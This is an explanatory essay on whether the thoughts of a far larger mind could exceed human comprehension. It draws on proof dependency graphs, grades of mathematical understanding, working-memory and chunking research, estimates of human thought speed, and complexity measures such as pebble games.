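# Whether the Thoughts of a Much Larger Mind Could Be Too Complex for Humans to Comprehend

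## The claim and what it means to comprehend a thought

Humans have a small memory, follow one or a few lines of inference at a time, and live for only some decades. A mind without those limits might reach true conclusions by routes that no human could follow. This worry is much older than computers. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) recalls that Thomas Aquinas considered certain truths about God to be beyond human reason and to be held on faith. The question has recently become practical because AI systems now produce long mathematical proofs that computers have checked but few people, if any, have read.

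A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under the post *AI risk, new executive summary*, put the claim in a strong form by imagining an interesting and useful concept that takes 100,000 pages of English to write down. No page would make sense to a reader who didn't have most of the other pages in mind, and the concept would have no shorter, higher-level version.

Length is the smallest difficulty, since someone who read forty pages an hour for eight hours a day would finish in under a year. The other two conditions together are the main problem. Readers of long books usually finish a chapter, remember the gist and forget the details. They can't do that if understanding each page requires most of the others and no shorter version exists, because no chapter can be understood on its own and there is no gist to remember.

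The commenter thought such concepts plausible but gave no example. Another participant objected that a person who cannot recite *Moby-Dick* may still have understood it, so understanding something is different from holding it all in mind at once. The objection is sound but limited, because *Moby-Dick* has chapters and a plot that a reader can retell in five minutes, while the imagined concept has no comparable parts or summary.

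### Chains and webs

A strand is one line of inference that a mind carries forward while others run at the same time. Someone choosing a job, a flat and a school for a child has three strands. They are interdependent, meaning that steps in one strand use results from another. The salary limits the rent, the flat's address determines the school, and the school's hours rule out some jobs. People usually cope by provisionally fixing one strand, working through the others and then going back to the first. A larger mind might carry all three, or even three thousand, forward together.

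A dependency graph is a diagram of a thought in which each step is a point and arrows show which earlier steps it uses. Two thoughts can each have ten steps, with every step producing a number, and still have very different graphs. In one thought, a chain, each step applies a small rule to the previous number, such as adding seven or halving it, and the graph has nine arrows. In the other, a web, each step combines all the earlier numbers by its own rule, and the graph has 45 arrows. Both thoughts have the same depth, which is the longest run of steps that a thinker must take one after another. They differ in width, which is the fewest intermediate results that a thinker must hold at once. A person working through the chain needs to remember only the latest number, while a person at the last step of the web needs all nine earlier numbers.

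An error in the first number also spreads differently. It reaches the tenth step of the chain by one route, but it reaches the tenth step of the web by 256, because a route through the web can include or skip each of the eight steps in between.

A dense web can still be easy to comprehend. Suppose a web starts from 1 and each step adds up all the numbers so far. The results are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256, and a reader who notices the doubling can replace the web with a chain of doublings. A thought is irreducible if no restatement in any concepts a human could learn brings it within human limits. The 100,000-page concept is irreducible by stipulation.

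Real arguments lie between the chain and the full web. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, mapped the dependencies among claims in 48 proofs that mathematicians had built with Coq, a program that checks every inference, and in four human works, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A typical claim depends directly on only a few others, while a small number of claims are used many times. The claims also form modules, clusters whose members depend on one another far more than on other claims. Interconnection can even increase a reader's confidence. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a chain of more than 700 steps probably contains a mistake, but several separate routes to the same claim can make up for a fault in one of them.

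None of these graphs looks like the hypothetical, in which every page depends on most of the others. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because people wrote or guided every proof in the sample, and they write proofs they can manage.

AI systems do write denser proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of the *Elements* without seeing Euclid's proofs. The graph of the human version has 1,889 arrows, while the graphs of the two newest models have more than 4,900 each. But much of the difference comes from arrows to definitions and axioms, many of which Euclid's text doesn't mention, and stating assumptions explicitly doesn't make a proof harder to follow. GPT-6 Astra, one of those two models, used an average of 375 words per proof, compared with 314 in the standard English translation of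 Euclid. The number of arrows is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of whether a person can comprehend a thought.

### Grades of comprehension

People use the word "understand" for several different achievements. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) treats understanding as a set of abilities, and uses a small example to show that a person can have some of them without the others.

The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, and in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². The theorem is that the product of two such sums is always another. One proof is a line of school algebra:

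(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The lowest grade of comprehension is checking each step. A reader multiplies out both sides, sees that the terms in abcd cancel, and can be sure that the equation holds. This is verification, or establishing that a conclusion follows, and a computer can do it. Surveying the whole proof takes a little more, because the reader must see that it consists only of expanding the product, adding and subtracting the same quantity, and regrouping. Even then, the reader may not see where the right-hand side came from. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

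The Gaussian integers help explain why the theorem is true. These are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The product of a + bi and a − bi is a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi, so a sum of two squares is the same thing as a norm. Any correct calculation with these numbers stays correct if every i is replaced with −i, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a sum of two squares. The right-hand side is the norm of (a + bi)(c + di).

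A reader who knows this reason can work out what happens when the problem changes. Replacing c + di with its mirror image, c − di, leaves the norm the same, so the product is still 65, but the squares change from 4² + 7² to 8² + 1², which is why 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways. If the sums have the form a² + 2b² instead, the same argument works with a square root of −2 in place of i. Someone who had only checked the algebra would have to start over for each change.

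The highest grade is producing the next such thought oneself, for instance by guessing that sums of four squares behave in the same way and finding a number system that explains it. (They do, and the system is William Rowan Hamilton's quaternions.)

To comprehend a thought, in the sense that matters for the claim, is to grasp how its parts together yield its conclusion, well enough to say what would change if a part changed. Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, propose testing this in students who might otherwise get by on matching symbols, by giving them a bad choice for one of the quantities in a proof and asking why the proof would then fail. Requiring the reader to also invent the next thought would be too strict, since most people who understand a theory could never have come up with it.

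Being able to check each step of a thought is not enough to comprehend it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The text is 166 pages long and comes with 616,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Gamburd, writing later that month, knew of no public statement by anyone who had read the text in full, yet the result stood. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on the future of pure mathematics, calls establishing a result and understanding why it holds "distinct achievements".

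Gamburd rightly does not treat the Navier–Stokes proof as an instance of the claim, since a proof that nobody has read may still be readable. The claim requires proofs whose interconnections are too intricate for any human to understand in a lifetime. Gamburd expects machines to produce such proofs before long but gives no example.

### What it is to understand a program

The condition that no shorter version exists is vaguer than it looks, and computer programs illustrate why. Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program. He returned to the subject in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (November 2026), after mathematicians complained that a large batch of OpenAI's proofs gave them no insight.

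On this account, to understand a program is to recognise familiar patterns, or motifs, in it. Letovsky's early system translated a program into a uniform notation and replaced each motif it recognised from a library with a short call by name. The rewritten program was meant to be shorter and so easier to understand. Letovsky suggests that proofs work similarly, and that how comprehensible a proof is depends largely on its length when written using a shared library of definitions and theorems. For example, the proof of the theorem on sums of two squares takes one line for a reader who already has the Gaussian integers and the norm, because the library contains the rest of the work. If a machine's proof uses the same pattern forty times without naming it, a reader can shorten the proof by supplying the name.

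Whether a shorter version of a thought exists depends on which library the reader has. A specialist may need only a page of routine steps for a proof that a student has no hope of following. The strong claim has to hold for every library a human could learn, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it is very hard to establish for any particular thought.

Letovsky allows that there may be criteria besides size, and an experiment points to one. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, filmed six professional programmers as they modified a program of about 300 lines that kept a small database of names and addresses. Their task was to add a command to restore a deleted record. One programmer used the existing delete routine as a model and found a line in it that added one to a count of changes. The documentation described the count correctly. He decided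 that restoring a record was also a change, and copied the line. But another part of the program, which he was not looking at, used the count to decide whether the database needed saving. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the count should have gone down.

A different line, whose purpose depended on a distant search routine, visibly puzzled four of the six. One of them traced its effects through the code until he found out what it did. A more experienced colleague immediately came up with a plausible but wrong explanation.

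The code used common programming patterns and was only 300 lines long. The programmers made mistakes because lines far apart in the code depended on each other, and because they tended to settle for the first explanation they found. Six people working under a 90-minute limit cannot show how common such failures are. The man who traced the line did understand it, so in this case interdependence meant that comprehension took more effort but was still possible.

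### Comprehension of what, by whom, and with what help

Disputes about incomprehensible minds often continue because the parties are talking about different things, such as a mind's output and the process that produces it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the AI system itself an "intellect we don't fully understand". Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. For example, a neural network might weigh a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate but useless, while giving only the top two would be clear but leave out facts that might have tipped the decision.

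That is a real difficulty for the applicant, but it does not show that the network has had a thought beyond human comprehension. People cannot say how they recognise faces either, as Yampolskiy notes, yet the thought "that is my sister" is easy to understand. A proof may likewise be entirely clear even if nobody understands how the machine that found it works. With the 100,000-page concept, the reader cannot understand the output itself, even though all of it is on the page.

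It also matters whether an individual or a community has to comprehend the thought. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the stages a mathematical result goes through: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it, other mathematicians digest it, and it enters the textbooks in its proper form. Mathematicians use "digestion" to mean turning a correct proof into one that people understand, and Tao stresses that neither authors nor their tools can do this alone. A community may know every part of a theory even if no member knows all of it. If each specialist can use the others' results without going through their proofs, the group may be able to answer what-if questions that no member could answer alone. However, this requires a thought that can be divided into modules, so it wouldn't work for a concept whose written explanation has no page that makes sense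 by itself.

The question also changes if a person can use paper or machines. *Draft/WIP*, a forum post on memory and intellectual progress, hypothesizes that a person can create a new concept only by holding its component concepts in mind together, and that whiteboards stretch this limit somewhat without removing it. In the LessWrong exchange about the 100,000 pages, one participant imagined an immortal human with a planet's worth of pencils and paper, who could work through every operation of a larger mind by hand. The participant granted that the person and the paper together would understand the larger mind's thought, but the person alone would not.

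A thought may be possible to comprehend in principle but not within a human lifetime. Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, asks what could count as understanding a proof with more steps than anyone could trace before dying. *The Power (and limits?) of Chunking*, a forum question about grouping ideas into bigger ones, contrasts concepts that a person must hold in mind all at once with those that someone of average intelligence could reach in twenty years by writing things down. No actual human could follow a thought that took a thousand years to work through, but only because no one lives that long.

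A very weak version of the claim is that one unaided person can't comprehend some thoughts in an afternoon, which is true of most of physics. The strongest version is that some thoughts could be beyond the comprehension of a whole community, even with unlimited time and any notes and machines it wanted.

### Prediction and comprehension

Failing to predict what a mind will do is different from failing to comprehend it afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold in their minds the range of things it might do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, uses chess as its classic example. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player must sometimes fail to predict a stronger one. This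 does not hold for a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly. An agent can also be hard to predict without being clever, if it searches among options that humans seldom consider.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them to form plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Arbital gives the example of showing an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century. If that person wanted a cooler house, they would have seen the point of running river water over its surfaces, but they would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

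Schools now teach both of these things to teenagers. People in the 11th century lacked facts that a patient teacher could have supplied, but their brains were as good as anyone's today. No amount of teaching would help a chimpanzee understand the same air conditioner. For the claim to be true, some larger mind's thoughts would have to be roughly as far beyond human understanding as the air conditioner is beyond the chimpanzee's. Strong uncontainability is compatible with this but does not show that it is true.

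In May 2026 an OpenAI model surprised mathematicians by disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the question, but they could understand the model's proof and, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), improve it significantly.

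It is also possible to predict an outcome without comprehending the thinking that produces it. A spectator who cannot follow any of a grandmaster's reasons can safely bet on the grandmaster against a beginner. Yampolskiy, who has argued that advanced AI is both unpredictable and incomprehensible, treats these as separate claims.

Setting prediction aside, the claim raises three questions. How much can a person hold and relate at once in the small store psychologists call working memory, after learning to treat familiar patterns as single items? What could stop someone from breaking a thought into pieces of that size? And if some thoughts can't be broken up this way, is the limit one of degree, which more time, memory or help would remove, or one of kind, which would remain whatever was added? The 100,000-page concept seems at first to involve a limit of degree, since a reader with an enormous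 memory could take it in, but it is harder to say whether that reader would still be human in any sense relevant to the question.

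## How much a human mind can hold at once

A person at the last step of the ten-step web needs nine earlier numbers at once. Most adults can repeat only about seven digits they have just heard, and repeating digits is easier than combining them. The size of working memory therefore determines how wide a web someone can get through unaided. Psychologists' measurements of working memory differ, partly because their experiments count different things.

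### Seven items, or four

The best-known figure comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which brought together two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard tones one at a time that differed only in pitch, and identified each by a number. They never confused two or three tones, but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenters added, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. In the other, people heard a list of digits, letters or words and repeated it in order. They could repeat at most about seven items.

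The limit on tones is a limit on information, which engineers measure in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and listeners got about 2.5 bits from each tone. The limit on lists is a limit on the number of items, which can each carry many bits or few. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and a binary digit (a 0 or a 1) carries one. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who could repeat seven decimal digits should also be able to repeat 23 binary digits, but people can manage only about nine. Miller suspected it was only a coincidence that both limits were about seven.

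Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that working memory treats as one item, however much it contains, so what counts as a chunk depends on what the person knows. *The Magical Number Seven* (2015), a short account of Miller's idea, gives the example of a word, which is one chunk to someone who speaks the language, while someone who doesn't must treat each sound as a separate chunk. People can also make chunks deliberately. Sidney Smith, a psychologist whose work Miller described, learned a different name for each short group of binary digits. In groups of three, 101 000 100 111 001 110 becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6, so eighteen items become six. With longer groups, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits.

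People who repeat a list usually rehearse it silently and group items as they go. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan collected results from many tasks that made both difficult, and argued that the real limit is only three to five chunks. Zhijian Chen and Cowan later tested this with word pairs that participants had learned so well that each pair worked as one chunk. As *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* recounts, participants who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs and however long the list was. When people could rehearse and had to get the order exactly right, they did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs, which suggests a limit of eight words. This is probably because rehearsing a pair takes longer than rehearsing a word.

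Neither seven nor four is the limit for every kind of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists spans of about eight for digits, nearly six for concrete words, four or five for colours, and only one or two for drawings of shaded cubes. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), Sergio Morra and colleagues ran five more experiments on whether the limit is four or seven, or depends on what one is counting. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* raises the possibility that two limits apply together, one on the total number of items and one on the number of groups. These disputes matter more to psychologists than to the claim about larger minds, because under any of the proposed limits an unaided person could not hold dozens of new and unrelated items.

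### Relating the items

Comprehending a thought is harder than remembering a list, because a person must also keep track of how the items fit together. People seem to lose track of these relations first. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which participants remembered word lists of different lengths and were then asked to recall a randomly chosen word from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list, so they still remembered the words but had lost track of where each one belonged.

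Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, proposed measuring how hard a mental step is by how many things a person has to relate in it. In a 1998 article, Halford, William Wilson and Steven Phillips argued that this number matters more than the number of items or the amount of information. "A dog is bigger than a cat" relates two things, while "two is to three as four is to six" relates four, because changing any one of the numbers breaks the proportion.

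In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues then looked for the largest number of variables people could manage. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading the kind of graph used, so that lack of training would not explain a failure. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic, such as cakes, and participants had to choose the wording of a description to match the chart.

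The charts showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake one point above frozen, and fresh carrot cake three points above frozen. The preference for freshness depends on the flavour, which is a two-way interaction, and a chart needs four bars to show it. In a three-way interaction, a third variable such as icing matters too. Carrot cake might strengthen the preference for freshness by two points when the cakes have icing and by five when they don't. Showing this takes eight bars. Each further variable with two values doubles the number, so a four-way interaction takes 16 bars and a five-way one takes 32. A reader can't study the variables one by one and add up the results, because averaging over any of them removes the interaction.

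Problems with more variables also take more reading. To separate the effect of the extra variables from that of the extra reading, the researchers compared a three-way problem, which had eight bars, with a pair of two-way problems that had eight bars in total and about as much text. They compared four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Participants also became less confident as the problems grew more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005). Halford and colleagues concluded that four related variables are at the limit of what people can process.

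A study of thirty people doing one kind of task cannot establish a universal limit. The descriptions were also awkward, since a sentence about a difference between differences is hard to follow even when the chart is simple. But the participants were experienced, and the comparisons kept the amount of material nearly constant, so the number of variables is the best explanation for the drop. The result applies to grasping the pattern in one's head. Someone with a pencil could subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract the differences, and get the right answer for five variables or ten without necessarily seeing how the variables worked together to produce it.

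Halford warned that people who face too many interacting factors at work may simplify the task by ignoring some of them, and so make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure. The programmers Letovsky and Soloway filmed did something similar when they settled for the first plausible explanation of a puzzling line of code.

Teachers encounter the same difficulty. In cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards, element interactivity is the extent to which a learner must process the elements of a subject together. A list of a hundred foreign words is a lot to learn but has low interactivity, because a student can learn each word separately. Solving (a + b)/c = d for a involves only four letters, but the student has to consider them together, because what can be done with one depends on where the others are.

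In *Complex ideas may be hard to learn*, Matuschak illustrates low element interactivity with traffic lights. A learner can quickly pick up what each colour and an arrow mean, and needs only one more sentence to combine them. But a newcomer to quantum computing may meet a sentence that uses many terms from the last few pages, none of them yet familiar. Element interactivity resembles the width of a dependency graph, except that it depends on the learner, since an expert may take in as one element something that a beginner has to assemble from five.

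### One strand at a time

A person following several lines of thought also has to divide attention among them. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people do two simple tasks in quick succession, such as saying "high" or "low" when they hear a tone and pressing a key when they see a letter. If the letter appears a full second after the tone, people respond to it at their normal speed. If it appears a twentieth of a second after the tone, they respond much more slowly, even though one task uses the ear and the voice and the other uses the eye and the hand. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In a 1994 review of decades of such experiments, Harold Pashler argued that people can perceive two signals at once but can choose only one response at a time, a limit known as the central bottleneck.

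Suppose that in each task a person takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it, 400 in all. The letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, so the person has perceived it by the 150th millisecond. But the choice about the tone lasts until the 300th, so the choice about the letter has to wait until then. The response to the letter takes 550 milliseconds instead of 400.

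Experimenters can test this account by making parts of the second task harder. If the letter is faint and takes 100 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response should not come any later, because the extra time passes during the wait. If choosing a key takes 100 milliseconds longer, the response should come 100 milliseconds later. Experiments have largely confirmed both predictions.

The bottleneck is not absolute. Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that some people lost almost all of the delay after practising two easy tasks for several sessions. Some psychologists think the two tasks share a limited resource, most of which goes to the first, rather than waiting in a strict queue. Choosing which key to press is also very different from following an argument.

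In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) nevertheless extend the conclusion to thinking in general, writing that people can pursue only one strand of thought at a time even when they don't have to move. A guest at a party can follow only one of many conversations, although hearing all the gossip would be more useful. Chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although examining them all together would be a great advantage in a timed game. Both examples concern deliberate thought, but a grandmaster also recognises promising moves without working through them, and the dual-task experiments don't show that this recognition is serial. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that people can pursue roughly one strand of deliberate inference at a time.

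### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, are better known for estimating the speed of that one strand of thought. They ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

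Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of perception and memory. In one kind of competition, contestants inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, which separates taking in the information from acting on it.

| Activity | Basis of Zheng and Meister's estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 120 words a minute, one bit per letter | 10 |
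| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 letters a second, one bit per letter | 28 to 45 |

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion.

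The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, as the table shows, and it depends on the level at which one measures. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Some laboratory estimates are lower. Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a set of signals was and how long people saw it (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, 2016). From the participants' errors, they estimated that the mental processes that select information for conscious attention handle only 3 to 4 bits per second.

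Other scientists have questioned what the estimate includes. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher rate. For conscious tasks, though, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an article on devices that connect brains to computers, Jiang (2026) points out that the measurements come from people acting through their bodies on fixed tasks. They count high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn, and do not show whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the head. Jiang doubts that such a stream could be many times faster, but treats this as a question for experiments.

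The slow rate matters less to the claim about incomprehensible thoughts than it first appears to. Even at 10 bits per second, a person could take in the roughly 300 million letters of the 100,000-page concept in about three years of eight-hour days.

The rate in bits per second measures how much uncertainty a person's choices resolve, not how complex the thinking behind them is. A mathematician may spend a year on a conjecture, but announcing that it is false conveys at most one bit. A few words can also call up a great deal of knowledge that speaker and listener already share, as Jiang notes.

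The restriction to one strand of thought is more relevant. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human prefrontal cortex, the brain region most associated with planning, has enough neurons for the brains of 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can fly, navigate and court a mate. They know of no convincing explanation for why it can't run several trains of thought. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal that could be in only one place, and that abstract thinking inherited this design. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister said the gap between the data rates of the senses and behaviour would be less extreme if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. The gap would still be about 100,000 to one. If the evolutionary explanation is right, the limit is peculiar to animal brains, and a mind with a different history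 may not have it.

### What experts add

Experts often seem to get around these limits by grouping items into familiar patterns. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions of about 25 pieces to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and not from a larger memory. The experiment had only three players, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

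An even larger gain came from practice with digits. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, S.F., who began with an ordinary span of seven digits. For about an hour a day, several days a week, S.F. listened to random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them. After more than 200 hours over some 20 months, he could repeat almost 80. S.F. was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. He used ages and dates for groups that made no sensible time, and later combined the groups into larger ones. But the basic groups stayed at three or four digits each, and when the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

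S.F. could not have kept 80 digits, or even 20 running times, in a working memory of about four chunks. In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed an explanation they called long-term working memory: with practice in a field, people learn to store new information quickly in long-term memory and keep only a few cues active for retrieving it. Ordinary reading offers evidence. When experimenters interrupt people mid-story with unrelated material, working memory should lose its contents, but readers take only about a third of a second longer to read the next sentence and understand the story as well as before. A skilled reader can therefore easily retrieve many more than four items, but only for texts on subjects familiar enough to store quickly.

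These results are compatible with the limit of about four, because it restricts how many items a person can relate at once, not how much information each one contains. Chunks can also contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of paragraphs made of phrases, phrases of words, words of letters, and letters of pen strokes. If every group had four members, one paragraph would contain 256 strokes, and a person holding four paragraphs in mind would be holding 1,024.

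But a person who treats a chunk as one item can't access the relations inside it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate this with speed, which relates distance to time. A driver who reads speed from a dial treats it as a single quantity and has room to think about the road. The driver can't tell from the needle what would happen to the speed if the same journey took twice as long. To work that out, the driver has to relate three quantities (speed, distance and time) instead of thinking about one.

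Chunks therefore help most when later steps of a thought use only the results of earlier ones. A mathematician can apply a theorem without thinking about its proof, just as the driver can use the dial. The 100,000-page concept has no such self-contained results. A reader would have to keep reopening the chunks, and could relate only about four of the details inside them at a time, unless someone found new concepts that made those details unnecessary.

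## What would make a thought irreducible

Calling a thought irreducible is vague unless we specify which human limit every restatement of it would exceed. A person can relate about four items in memory at once and lives for about two and a half billion seconds. Understanding a thought might require relating more items than memory allows, more time than a lifetime, or both.

### Length, depth and width

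A dependency graph gives three measures of a thought's size. Length, the number of steps, determines how long a person working alone will take. Depth, the longest run of steps that must be done in order, determines how long a mind with unlimited strands would take, since it could do all the other steps at the same time. Width determines how much memory the thought requires.

Suppose a thought has ten strands of a hundred steps each. If the strands meet only at the end, a person can work through them one at a time, combining each new conclusion with the previous result, and never hold more than three results at once. But if every step uses the latest results of all ten strands, the person has to keep the ten old results until the last of the ten new ones is ready, which means holding twenty at the busiest moment. Both thoughts have about a thousand steps and a depth of about a hundred. They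 differ only in width, so width is the best measure of how much the strands depend on one another.

### Shortest descriptions and running times

Two other measures of complexity are better known. The first, Kolmogorov complexity, is named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of π, so those digits have low complexity. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of rolls. Kolmogorov complexity is the obvious way to state precisely the condition that the 100,000-page concept has no shorter version.

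Kolmogorov complexity does not measure interdependence, though. The list of die rolls has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length, but no roll depends on any other, so a reader can go through them one at a time. The ten interdependent strands could all follow one simple rule from simple starting values. Their complexity would then be low, but a person would still have to hold twenty results in mind to work through them.

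There is also no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program proves that an object's complexity is low, but no general method can prove that it is high, because there may be a shorter program that no one has found. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) uses the measure to argue that an AI system in a complex environment cannot combine excellent performance with an explanation that is both faithful and easy to interpret. The paper acknowledges that there is little hope of computing its indicator of the environment's complexity in practice, and that the conflict would disappear if a short program could do the system's job.

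In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time it takes to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. The die rolls have little logical depth, because their shortest program contains the whole list and just prints it. A table of the planets' positions over the next ten thousand years has more, because a short program has to start from today's positions and work through the motion in between.

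Despite its name, logical depth is not the depth of a dependency graph. It measures running time, and so it can't separate a thought that is merely slow from one that needs a large memory. A chain of a billion steps may have great logical depth if there is no quicker way to its last number, yet it is no wider than a chain of ten. (Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", the absence of any shortcut to the outcome of a process, is also about time.)

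### The pebble game

Computer scientists study width with a one-player game played on a dependency graph. *Pebbling Arguments for Tree Evaluation* (2013) explains that a pebble on a point marks a result the thinker currently knows, and that the memory used is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at any moment.

The player starts with an empty board and has to get a pebble onto the conclusion. Points with no arrows into them are given facts, and the player can put a pebble on one at any time. The player can put a pebble on any other point only when every point with an arrow into it already has one. The player can remove any pebble at any time, which amounts to forgetting that result, and can work it out again later.

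A pyramid of six points makes a good first board. The bottom row has three facts, A, B and C. In the middle row, D depends on A and B, and E depends on B and C. The conclusion, F, depends on D and E.

| Move | Pebbles on the board | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Place A | A | 1 |
| Place B | A, B | 2 |
| Place D | A, B, D | 3 |
| Remove A | B, D | 2 |
| Place C | B, C, D | 3 |
| Place E | B, C, D, E | 4 |
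| Remove B and C | D, E | 2 |
| Place F | D, E, F | 3 |

The player needs four pebbles, and no order of moves uses fewer. F requires D and E together, so one of them must already be on the board when the player places the other. The two facts beneath the second point must also be on the board then, which makes four pebbles.

The pebble count includes the new result and the earlier results it depends on, so a chain needs two pebbles and the ten-step web needs ten.

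Larger boards of nearly equal length can differ greatly in width. In a complete binary tree, every point except the given facts depends on two others, and no two points depend on the same one. *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution* (2008) gives h + 2 as the number of pebbles needed for a binary tree or a pyramid, where h is the number of arrows from the bottom row to the top.

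| Graph | Length | Depth | Pebbles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Complete binary tree | 1,023 | 10 | 11 |
| Pyramid | 1,035 | 45 | 46 |

The chain is by far the deepest and narrowest of the three. In the tree, a player who has finished one branch must keep its result while working through the neighbouring branch, so each extra level requires one more pebble.

The pyramid needs more than four times as many pebbles as the tree, though the two have almost the same number of points. *Hardness of Approximation in PSPACE and Separation Results for Pebble Games* (2023) points out that merging points of a binary tree produces a pyramid of the same height. A binary tree as tall as the 1,035-point pyramid would have about 35 trillion points and would also need 46 pebbles, so merging shortens the work enormously without reducing the memory it takes. An argument that reuses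 its results many times can therefore be quite short and still require holding many of them in memory at once.

Someone working without notes who could hold only four results in mind, counting the one they were working out, could follow a chain of reasoning of any length. But they could not get through a complete binary tree of more than seven results or a pyramid of more than six, however long they spent. Each result may be a familiar chunk that contains a great deal.

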